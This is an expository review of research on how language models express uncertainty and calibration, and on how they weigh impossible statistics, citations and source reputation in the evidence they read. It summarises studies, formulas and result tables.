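Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied the hedges that models write themselves. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic 284 multiple-choice questions on many subjects, using 49 prompts, which produced 125,244 answers. When the prompt contained only the question, about 5% of answers included an expression of certainty or uncertainty. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised this to 16%, and prompting the models to express their confidence raised it to 65%.

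Across all the prompts that added an instruction, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed uncertainty. The models were badly overconfident, since only 53% of their confident answers were right. Their wording was still somewhat related to accuracy, because only 32% of the hedged answers were right. Random guessing would have scored 25%.

To test how people respond to these expressions, the researchers showed 25 participants questions about the capitals of little-known countries. Each question came with the opening words of a reply from an AI called Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's". The participants had to choose between relying on Marvin and looking up the answer later. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the opening was either confident or plain, such as "The answer is", and looked up the answer about 90% of the time when Marvin hedged. Readers evidently take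 the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence, and most of the models' answers to a bare question had no hedge.

In a second experiment, three new groups of 25 answered 50 questions each and learned after every decision whether it was correct. They gained a point for relying on a right answer and lost one for relying on a wrong answer. When Marvin expressed certainty only about right answers and doubt only about wrong ones, participants made the correct decision 97% of the time.

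For another group, Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 questions and perfectly calibrated afterwards. These participants made the correct decision on 76% of the early questions and 86% of the later ones. When Marvin instead hedged on five right answers, the figures were 66% and 98%. Participants recovered from Marvin's excessive caution but not fully from its overconfidence. But the groups were small, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying, which probably raised the scores.

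Zhou and colleagues also looked for the origin of the overconfidence. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, the base models expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while versions trained on human preferences did the reverse. A GPT-3 version trained only on example answers still resembled the base model, so the reversal seems to have come with preference training.

In that kind of training, a reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. The researchers gave one public reward model differently worded replies to questions about capitals. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

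The human ratings used to train this reward model showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the answers people rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers, at 2.95% against 2.72%. So the raters tended to pass over answers that expressed doubt, but they did not reward emphatic confidence. The comparison doesn't control for answer quality, and some hedged answers may have been rejected because they were worse.

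These results are evidence against the idea that pretraining makes models overconfident, since the base models preferred to hedge. But a model can hedge often and still hedge in the wrong places, and the comparison measured only how often the base models hedged, not whether they hedged on the answers they got wrong.

### Whether a model has its own scale

A model might use "probably" and "I think" differently from people but still use each one consistently. If so, a reader who learned its habits could work out how confident it was. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*

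They asked 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questions from 11 datasets and told them to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each sentence *s* they then sampled *K* more answers to the same question and had another model judge which of these contradicted it:

confidence(*s*) = 1 − (number of contradicting answers ÷ *K*)

The internal confidence of a hedge is the average of these values over all sentences that contain it. If a model writes "I think" in three sentences with confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the internal confidence of "I think" is 0.7. Liu and Cohan also calculated a value for sentences without a hedge.

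Within a dataset, these averages predicted the confidence of new sentences fairly well, with typical errors between 0.08 and 0.16. When the averages were applied to a different dataset, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and for GPT-5 from 0.11 to 0.26. A given hedge also tended to accompany more consistent answers on datasets where the model was more accurate. A reader who learned what "likely" meant in a model's answers to easy questions would therefore misjudge it on hard ones.

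Most models' hedges ranked in a similar order across datasets. But much of this agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging, so for most models, whether a sentence is hedged carries more information than which hedge it uses. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. It stayed almost the same for Qwen3-1.7B, at 0.78.

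Liu and Cohan conclude that models struggle to distinguish hedges by internal confidence because the values for different hedges lie close together, though how close is partly a matter of interpretation. They measured the spread as the standard deviation divided by the mean, which ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. With an average confidence of 0.7, a ratio of 0.2 would mean a standard deviation of 0.14, so confidence could still differ somewhat between "probably" and "possibly". The method also counts a repeated mistake as high confidence, and the instruction to use one hedge per sentence may have changed how the models normally write. All the models had been through preference training, so the study cannot separate its effects from those of pretraining.

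Telling models that they had good access to their own uncertainty didn't help in Liu and Cohan's tests. The values for different hedges moved closer together in all four models they tried it on, and in Llama 3.1 8B the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13. Earlier work had found that the same instruction made models' hedges agree better with how people read them.

### Hesitation as a style

Models can also overuse hedges that sound doubtful without pointing to any evidence. Bakhshi compared 75 essays by human experts and 75 by other human writers, all from before ChatGPT, with 75 that GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote on the experts' topics. This "performed" hesitancy appeared 0.114 times per sentence in the models' essays, about twice the rate in either human group (0.057 and 0.058). The models used "genuine" markers of uncertainty 0.242 times per sentence, less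 often than the experts (0.283) but more often than the other writers (0.182).

The models also ended 24% of their essays by leaving the question open, compared with 2.7% for experts and 8% for the other writers. Bakhshi suggests that phrases such as "remains an open question" may be a surface pattern that models have learned to use by reflex. The four models did not differ significantly on the study's combined measures.

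One of these measures is meant to capture how far a text's rhetoric exceeds its evidence:

divergence = (rhetorical devices × performed hesitancy) ÷ (genuine markers + 1)

Each term is a rate per sentence. The models averaged 0.017, compared with 0.009 for experts and 0.012 for the other writers. Genuine markers hardly affect the score, because at the average rates above the divisor is 1.28 for experts and 1.24 for models, a difference of about 3%. The score therefore mostly reflects rhetoric and performed hesitancy rather than evidence.

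The study has more serious weaknesses. A language model did the annotation, and Bakhshi did not formally check its reliability against human coders. The prompt also told the models to acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty, while the human writers, as far as we know, had no such instruction. Bakhshi argues that this instruction probably reduced performed hesitancy, so ordinary output would contain more of it. But the instruction could just as well have increased performed hesitancy, because a model can comply by using doubtful wording even when it is not uncertain. The study gives reason to suspect that models' hesitation is stylistic, but a fair test would give people and models the same assignment.

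### A direction for expressed doubt

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examines how models represent doubt internally. It compares the doubt a model expresses with its uncertainty about meaning, which the researchers measure by semantic entropy. They sample several answers, put those with the same meaning into one group, and calculate

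entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers that all mean the same thing give an entropy of zero, however differently the model words them. The ten answers about the bridge, split six, three and one, give 0.90.

To measure expressed doubt, Ji and colleagues had another model score how uncertain each answer sounded. They then selected the questions with the most and the least doubtful answers. For each layer of the network, they took the activations at the last token of every question, averaged them within each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

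direction = average for doubtful questions − average for confident questions

Finally, they scaled the result to a length of one. From the middle layers onward, this direction clearly separated the two groups of questions, and directions from three different sets of trivia questions were similar. Adding the direction to a model's activations made its answers more hesitant, and subtracting it made them more confident. This worked in versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, though the effect was weaker in Qwen2.5. The direction therefore has a causal effect on the wording.

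Expressed doubt and semantic entropy were only loosely related. Averaged over the three question sets, the correlation was 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.28 for Mistral 7B, 0.32 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.60 for Llama 3.1 70B. Many false answers had high entropy but confident wording. The correlations somewhat understate how well the wording matches the model's uncertainty, because a model that replies "I don't know" every time expresses a lot of doubt but has an entropy of zero. This may explain why the correlation for Llama 3.1 8B was only 0.05 on the set where it refused 43% of the questions.

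Ji and colleagues then tried to close the gap. When they detected a likely hallucination, they added the direction to the model's activations, with a strength that depended on how far the model's semantic entropy exceeded the doubt it expressed. The table shows percentages of all questions, averaged over the three sets.

| Model | Confident wrong answers | Refusals | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
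| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

Confident wrong answers fell by roughly 30%, mainly because the models gave fewer wrong answers rather than hedging more of them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 25.7% as the model refused more often, which accounts for about two thirds of the improvement. The remaining third came from wrong answers that now contained a hedge.

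The researchers also tried adding random directions to Llama 3.1 8B. On one question set, random directions reduced confident wrong answers from 23.3% to 20.1% and the real direction reduced them to 19.0%, so most of the effect there had little to do with doubt. On the other two sets, the real direction worked much better than random ones. On one of them, it lowered the rate from 40.2% to 26.2%, while random directions lowered it only to 35.2%.

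A model that can express more or less doubt without any change in what it knows may well have learned the form of hedging without its function. In these models, expressed doubt was weakly connected to what the model knew, and the connection was stronger in the largest one. The experiments used only short answers and post-trained models, so they don't show whether the direction already exists after pretraining.

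### Training confidence to match accuracy

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its accuracy on similar questions as the target. The survey *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) identifies this as the first work of its kind. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the approach from short answers to paragraphs in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They call a paragraph linguistically calibrated if a reader can use it to make calibrated predictions about related questions.

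Their training has two steps. The base model writes many paragraphs on the same subject. Another model combines them into a one-paragraph summary and states each claim with a level of confidence based on how many of the paragraphs contain it. For example, if 90% of them name the same band, the summary names that band with high confidence. The researchers then fine-tune the base model on these summaries.

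In the second step, reinforcement learning, a model that stands in for the reader sees a paragraph and assigns probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is

reward = ln(probability assigned to the correct answer)

A paragraph receives a reward of −0.51 if it leads the reader to give the correct answer a probability of 0.6, and −3.00 if the probability is 0.05, so confidently misleading the reader is heavily penalized. On average, the reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match the true ones. Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with this reward. It became significantly better calibrated than models fine-tuned only to be factual, with similar accuracy, and the improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions and to biographies.

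Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied the idea to models that reason before they answer. Developers usually reward these models only for correct answers, which encourages guessing. Damani and colleagues have the model also state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and subtract a penalty:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the Brier score, a measure from weather forecasting. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is highest when it states *p*, and that reward is *p*². With *p* = 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49 if the model states 70% and 0.40 if it states 100%. Since *p*² grows with *p*, the expected reward is also highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

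Not every scoring rule that rewards honest confidence has this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right would score −0.19 on average. The model could score higher, at 0, by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it.

The researchers trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that each came with several paragraphs. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. The table compares the results on such questions and on six other datasets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

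| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC | ECE, other datasets | AUC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward almost eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and reduced accuracy very little. On the other datasets the error was still 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true. In mathematics, the same reward lowered the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

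In the first row, the base model's stated confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. That fits the claim that pretraining leaves stated confidence insensitive to grounding, but a base model may also do badly because it can't follow an instruction to rate itself.

In these tests, the model trained with the new reward also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a confidence number. Without the analysis, its ECE on familiar questions rose only to 0.09. Prompting the model trained only for correctness to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34. Prompting for the analysis therefore improved calibration much less than rewarding accurate statements of uncertainty did.

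Wang and colleagues found a limit to this method when they used the same reward to train Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained. Its ECE fell, but its AUC didn't rise. The model had mostly shifted its confidence between a few high values to match its average accuracy, and hadn't learned to give lower confidence to the answers more likely to be wrong. Even after training, its average confidence was only 9.7% lower on a hard set of mathematical problems than on an easier one, although its accuracy was 39.1% lower.

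Wang and colleagues attribute this to how rarely the models express low confidence before training. Qwen3-8B and two other models initially stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only outputs that a model produces, and they prove that the training signal for each confidence value is proportional to how often the model uses it. A model that almost never writes "30%" therefore learns little about when to write it.

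To fix this, Wang and colleagues fine-tune the model before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each answer's target confidence is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a problem 40% of the time, its correct answers get a target of 70% and its wrong ones 20%. The training data contain equal numbers of answers for each target value, so the model practises the whole range. The fine-tuning improved ECE and AUC with all five reinforcement learning methods they tested, and accuracy stayed about the same. Another recent method, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the Brier penalty but also uses the confidence the model expresses in its reasoning.

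Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained for faithful calibration instead. Their main reward depends on how closely a model's stated confidence in each sentence matches the consistency of its sampled answers. The model also predicts how good this match is, and training gives extra weight to well-matched answers for which the prediction was accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, average faithfulness over ten datasets rose from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, but these larger models were only prompted, while the small ones were trained for a goal very close to this score. The small models also learned to state numbers rather than to hedge, and a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then turned the numbers into phrases.

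These results suggest that models could have learned to match their confidence to their accuracy much earlier if training had rewarded it. The training sets were small compared with a pretraining corpus, and they seem to have taught the models to use information they already had more than to acquire new facts. One of Damani and colleagues' comparisons supports this, because the model trained only for correctness had information about its accuracy that its stated confidence did not reflect. On the questions with paragraphs, the average probability it gave to the tokens of its answers separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.72, while its stated confidence had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

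The case is weaker on mathematics, where the token probabilities had an AUC of only 0.52, but training with the calibration reward raised the AUC of stated confidence to 0.67. The training either created a new signal or used an existing one that the token probabilities didn't reveal. The second is possible because a reasoning model usually settles on an answer before writing it down, which makes the final tokens look certain. Most of these models learned to state a percentage when prompted for one. Apart from Band and colleagues' work with Llama 2, there is little evidence yet that this training also teaches a model when to write "probably" without being asked.

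## How models weigh the evidence they read

A model that invents a reference or writes "certainly" too freely may lack the fact it needs. Tests of reading are different because the experimenter puts the evidence in the prompt. If a model accepts a claim because of an impossible statistic, a gap in its memory doesn't explain the mistake. The model may still be unable to spot the flaw, so a good experiment also tests whether it can do so when asked.

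### One claim, six presentations

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley ran such an experiment with workplace chat threads. In one thread, an investment team wants to know what share of customers a software company keeps. A senior partner guesses 85%, a bank's report gives 82%, and an outside company says 80%. The team's analyst says 49%. Someone then asks the AI assistant for its best estimate. Two other scenarios concern the return on an advertising campaign and the prevalence of a disease in a county.

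The researchers varied which sources agreed with each other and how the analyst presented the figure. In the customer thread, the analyst presented it in six different ways.

| Presentation | What the analyst adds to the figure of 49% |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | Nothing |
| Sound method | 18 months of data on 2,400 accounts, with a standard statistical correction |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same, with a 95% confidence interval of 46–52% |
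| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same, with an interval of 48.97–49.03% and a tiny *p*-value |
| Unsuitable method | Technical terms from a kind of analysis that doesn't fit the question |
| Unsuitable method with statistics | The same, with a measure of how well the analysis fits the data |

A 95% confidence interval shows how far off an estimate might be because of chance in the sample. For a share of 49% among 2,400 accounts, the usual formula gives a margin of

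1.96 × √(0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 2,400) = 0.02

or two percentage points either way. The impossible interval has a margin of 0.03 points, which would take more than ten million accounts.

The flaws in the other two scenarios are harder to see and less clear-cut. The advertising test covers 14 regions, which can be divided into two groups of seven in 3,432 ways. A statistical test that compares the real division with all the possible ones can't give a *p*-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003, but the analyst reports 0.00003. The message doesn't name the statistical test, so a reader has to guess that this limit applies. In the disease scenario, the analyst reports a correlation of 0.97. Pradhan and Goley put the ceiling for such data at about 0.75 because the measurements are noisy, but they also mention published correlations of up to 0.87, so 0.97 is implausible but not impossible.

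They measured the analyst's influence with the Source Preference Index:

SPI = (*ŷ* − *c*) ÷ (*a* − *c*)

Here *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* is the analyst's figure and *c* is the average of the other sources' figures. The SPI is 0 if the model's estimate equals that average and 1 if it equals the analyst's figure. In the thread above, *a* is 49% and *c* is 82.3%, so if the model answers 54%, the SPI is (54 − 82.3) ÷ (49 − 82.3), or 0.85.

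### What moved the estimates

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think. When the analyst disagreed with everyone else, a bare claim had little influence. A sound method with valid statistics raised the SPI by 0.45 on average. To isolate the effect of impossible statistics, the researchers compared how much each kind added to the method alone:

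(SPI with impossible statistics − SPI with method only) ÷ (SPI with valid statistics − SPI with method only) ≈ 0.74

Impossible statistics therefore added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics should add none. That standard is lenient, since a reader might reasonably trust an analyst less after seeing an impossible number.

A precise number might also pull a model's estimate toward it without making its source more credible. To check this, the researchers asked the models which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. Depending on the model, they chose the analyst in 7–36% of threads when the analyst made a bare claim and in 76–100% when the analyst gave impossible statistics. But describing the method alone was enough for 62–98%, so much of the increase came from the description of the data.

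Messages with an unsuitable method moved the models' estimates hardly more than a bare claim did, even though they were full of technical terms and some included statistics. This counts against the idea that models respond only to form. OLMo came closest to responding that way, choosing the analyst as the most credible source in 78% of threads with an unsuitable method and statistics, compared with 9% of threads with a bare claim. The other five models chose the analyst in 26–37% of threads with an unsuitable method and statistics.

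It's less clear what the models were responding to. The messages with a sound method also included more detail about where the data came from, so the models may have favored concrete detail over jargon without assessing whether the method suited the question.

### Finding the flaw

The researchers also showed each model the analyst's message alone and asked for a statistical review. All six models criticised every valid message too, so the researchers counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw. In the customer scenario, 95–100% of reviews identified it. In the disease scenario, five models found the flaw 75–97% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 20%. In the advertising scenario, no model found it more than 23% of the time.

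The customer scenario and, except for GPT-5.4, the disease scenario are therefore the main cases where the models could find the flaw when asked but ignored it in the thread. In the advertising scenario, they mostly couldn't find it even when asked, which is enough to explain why they ignored it.

Results also differ widely between the scenarios behind the 74% average. For each source, Pradhan and Goley calculated how far the model's average estimate moved when that source switched between a high and a low figure. The table shows the analyst's share of the total movement in the customer threads. Equal weighting would give each of the four sources 25%.

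| Model | Method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 35% | 65% | 51% |

Impossible statistics added nothing to the analyst's influence on Opus and Sonnet, and one point to the analyst's influence on GPT-5.4. By the researchers' standard, these three models correctly handled the flaw that was easiest to see, at least on average over all the threads. In the other two scenarios, impossible statistics gave the analyst at least as much influence on every model as valid ones did.

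When Opus had to choose the most credible source in the customer threads, it picked the analyst 94% of the time if the analyst gave only the method, 98% if the analyst gave valid statistics and 52% if the statistics were impossible.

Even in these threads, the models rarely wrote about the impossible statistics. Among the five models whose reasoning was available, between 12% and 29% of the reasoning texts questioned them, and about half to three quarters of those still endorsed the analyst. In one case, Sonnet called the interval "suspicious" but settled on an estimate of around 52–55%, close to the analyst's 49%. This is somewhat reasonable, because the analyst was the only person in the thread to describe any data, and a badly calculated interval doesn't make the estimate wrong. But when Opus reviewed a similar message alone, it worked out the correct interval and rejected the analyst's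 as about 50 times too narrow.

### Telling models what to check

Pradhan and Goley then added one of three instructions to the prompt. The first, to evaluate all sources critically, had little effect. The second told the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent. The third listed the kinds of flaw in the experiment, such as an interval too narrow for the sample. In practice, nobody could write that list without already knowing what was wrong, so the researchers used it to see the most a prompt could achieve.

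The table shows the SPI before and after they added the checklist, again with the analyst disagreeing with everyone.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 → 0.28 |
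| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 → 0.12 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.11 |

The checklist made all six models somewhat better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones, since the difference in the weight they gave the two grew. It still failed as a defence, because Qwen and OLMo gave impossible statistics more weight than before, and Opus and Sonnet also discounted sound evidence. The researchers conclude that prompting produces blanket scepticism, because no model came to trust impossible statistics much less without also trusting valid ones less, but the growing difference supports a milder conclusion.

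### Inside the models

Pradhan and Goley trained probes on the activations of Qwen and OLMo at the end of the prompt to see what the models represent while they read. One probe separated sound from unsuitable methods, and another separated valid from impossible statistics. They trained each probe on one scenario and tested it on another.

At layer 8 of 64, the method probe transferred well, with an average AUC of 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. The probe for valid statistics scored 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. Counting technical terms couldn't explain the method probe's result. Unsuitable messages had a higher density of these terms in two scenarios and a lower one in the third, so a classifier based on density was often wrong in a new scenario. The models apparently have a representation of whether a method fits its setting that carries over between subjects, but no comparable representation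 of whether the numbers are possible.

The researchers also report that probes could detect whether the statistics were valid when the models saw the message alone, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88. These scores overstate the evidence because each test was scored as the AUC or one minus the AUC, whichever was higher, so a probe that was wrong every time got a perfect score. Probes trained on the disease scenario were always wrong on the other two. This could happen if a probe responded to long strings of zeros, which appear in the impossible statistics of the customer and advertising scenarios but not in those of the disease scenario. During the group discussion, a probe trained and tested on customer threads alone separated valid from impossible statistics almost perfectly in OLMo, so the model represented the difference, though not in a form that generalised.

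The researchers also used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to test which parts of the model affected its answer. They added noise to the analyst's words, which spoiled the model's answer, and then restored the original activations at one layer and one part of the text at a time. They measured how much of the answer came back:

recovery = (restored − corrupted) ÷ (original − corrupted)

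Each term is the expected first digit of the model's estimate. This measure is crude because a prevalence of 10.5% starts with a smaller digit than one of 2.5%.

In Qwen, restoring the analyst's description mattered most in the earlier layers, and from about layer 50 the position where the model writes its answer mattered more. The curves for valid and impossible statistics were nearly identical. The description had much more effect when the analyst stood alone than when other sources agreed, though a lone claim is the kind a careful reader would most want to check. To make tracing possible, the researchers had the model answer without reasoning first, so the results may not apply when it reasons at length.

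### Four stages of OLMo 3

Pradhan and Goley tested four released versions of OLMo 3 from different points in post-training. The first had been through supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. The second had also been through direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The last two had further reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers software can check. The table shows differences in SPI when the analyst stood alone.

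| Stage | Sound minus unsuitable method | Valid minus impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| Preference optimisation | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, OLMo 3.0 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, OLMo 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

The researchers describe the improvement in the first column as steady, but it dipped after preference optimisation. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model better at distinguishing methods but only very slightly more sensitive to impossible numbers. At the first two stages, the difference between valid and impossible statistics was too small to distinguish from zero.

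These results show that preference training and reinforcement learning didn't create the weakness in OLMo 3. It could have come from pretraining or supervised fine-tuning, but the researchers didn't test the base model, so they can't tell which. Pradhan and Goley suggest how pretraining could have caused it. In published text, analytical language usually accompanies decent evidence, and the statistics are almost always consistent, so a model gets little practice at spotting impossible ones. They acknowledge that they didn't test this explanation.

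### Adding a citation

Citations are much more common than impossible statistics. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) tested seven models on 110,282 true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine, presented with real citations, with fabricated ones and with none. Another model, Qwen3-8B, judged whether each response was wrong.

Attaching a fabricated citation to a true claim raised the error rate in every model, by 3.2 percentage points for DeepSeek V3.2 and up to 22.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. This needs explaining, because one would expect a citation to make a true claim more believable. Khurana and colleagues describe the extra errors as models denying correct facts under the pressure of authority.

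For some models, a tendency to reject claims with doubtful citations explains the pattern better. Fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims by 6.5 to 13.9 points in Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. A model with this tendency will reject more true claims as well as more false ones, so it will make more errors on the true claims and fewer on the false. Rejecting a claim because its source doesn't exist may even be a sign that the model takes grounding into account.

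Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so suspicion of fabricated sources can't be the whole explanation. But many of the "real" citations didn't support their claims. For general knowledge, the researchers had no suitable references, so they borrowed author names, journals and years from the other subjects. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both true and false claims when the citation was fabricated, which fits neither suspicion nor simple deference.

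The journal's prestige made almost no difference to error rates, which varied by 0.5 to 3.7 points across four levels of prestige, in no consistent order. The citation's position mattered more, and opening with "According to" and the source was usually the riskiest format. Another weakness is the judge, a small model that couldn't look up sources and may have marked some answers wrong for repeating a fabricated reference rather than for getting the fact wrong.

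### Trusting a name

Names do affect which source a model chooses. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, gave 12 models pairs of news stories with the same content, attributed each to a different outlet, and asked which had the higher journalistic standards. The larger models consistently favoured certain outlets, and models with strong preferences tended to agree on the ranking.

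A further experiment used real articles about 3,855 news events, each covered by a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose. Telling the models not to favour any source did little to reduce their preference for certain outlets and sometimes strengthened it.

Some of the models' preferences were sensible. When asked for a research paper to read, models chose the one labelled with the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time if the papers were about health, but 19% of the time if they were about computer vision. Other preferences depended only on wording. A source described by its age often ranked differently from one described by the year it was founded, although both descriptions give the same information.

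Khan and colleagues also looked for the origin of these preferences by counting how often each outlet's name appeared together with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining datasets. The counts didn't explain the rankings, since Fox News had a high count but a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks. This rules out only a very simple explanation, because the counts didn't separate praise of an outlet's standards from criticism. Both pretraining and post-training seem to contribute, though the study didn't establish the cause. Similar pretraining data may explain why the models agree, but two models built on the same Llama base had markedly different preferences after different post-training.

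Trust in a name can also follow the outlet's real record. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, showed models screenshots of news articles and changed only the name or logo at the top. In their main model, trust in eight outlets had a rank correlation of 0.88 with professional ratings, though with so few outlets the true figure could be much lower. The outlet's identity had about 1.8 times as much effect as whether the article was well sourced or full of warning signs. A named author or an authority mentioned in the text didn't have this effect. But the models were asked whether this was a credible "news source", so it's not surprising that their answers depended more on the source than on the article.

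Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, attributed the same meaningless New Age statements to a physicist or a spiritual leader, which left only the fit between speaker and wording to judge. People found the physicist more credible, but six models, each tested in two formats, favoured the spiritual leader in ten of the 12 cases and were neutral in the other two. When Guan rewrote the statements in the vocabulary of physics, keeping them meaningless, the models favoured the physicist in ten cases. The result is preliminary because Guan used only two statements of each kind, but as in the earlier result about methods, credibility depended on whether the language suited its setting.

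The same models could also use a record of accuracy. Guan gave them 20 weeks of river forecasts from two invented villagers, one of whom was right 18 times and the other 10. Every model rated a new forecast as more likely to be true when it came from the more accurate villager, by 15.5 to 41.1 points out of 100. Neither villager had a title or a reputation, so only the record could have made the difference.

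### Why adding references can fail

Earlier work seems to contradict the idea that signs of rigour persuade models. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) used web pages that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. Models read two paragraphs at a time, one supporting "yes" and the other "no", and gave a one-word answer. A paragraph's win rate is the share of these trials in which the model gave the answer that the paragraph supported. For example, a paragraph paired with five opposing paragraphs, in both orders, appears in ten trials. If the model gives that paragraph's answer in seven of them, its win rate is 70%.

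Wan and colleagues then had a language model edit the paragraphs. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Making a paragraph more obviously relevant raised it a lot, even when the only change was an opening sentence saying the text was about the question. They conclude that models rely heavily on relevance and largely ignore stylistic features that people find important.

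Their models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are old, but age alone doesn't explain the result. *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite with models from the same period. The study gave ChatGPT, Vicuna and Alpaca false statements, such as that water is toxic, in the style of tweets, blogs, news reports and research papers. The models gave fewer correct answers the more authoritative the style was.

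The tasks differ in how much else the model could rely on, and a marker may count for more when there is less to compare it with. Bian and colleagues gave the model a single text to weigh against its own knowledge. Wan and colleagues gave it two full paragraphs, both with arguments and often with facts, so a few extra references added little. In the chat threads of *Trust, but Don't Verify*, the other three sources gave hardly any reason for their figures, and the analyst's method was the most detailed evidence.

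The additions weren't equivalent either. A list of references indicates that support exists elsewhere, while a description of 2,400 accounts gives information about the evidence itself. It is sensible for a model to ignore the references and respond to the description, even if it then fails to check the numbers.

The measures also differ in sensitivity. The SPI registers a fall in an estimate from 82% to 70%, but a one-word answer changes only if the shift is large enough to turn "no" into "yes". Similarly, journal names may affect a choice between two otherwise identical papers without visibly changing whether a model accepts a claim it already tends to accept or reject. Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same messages through both tasks.

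### Weighing real results

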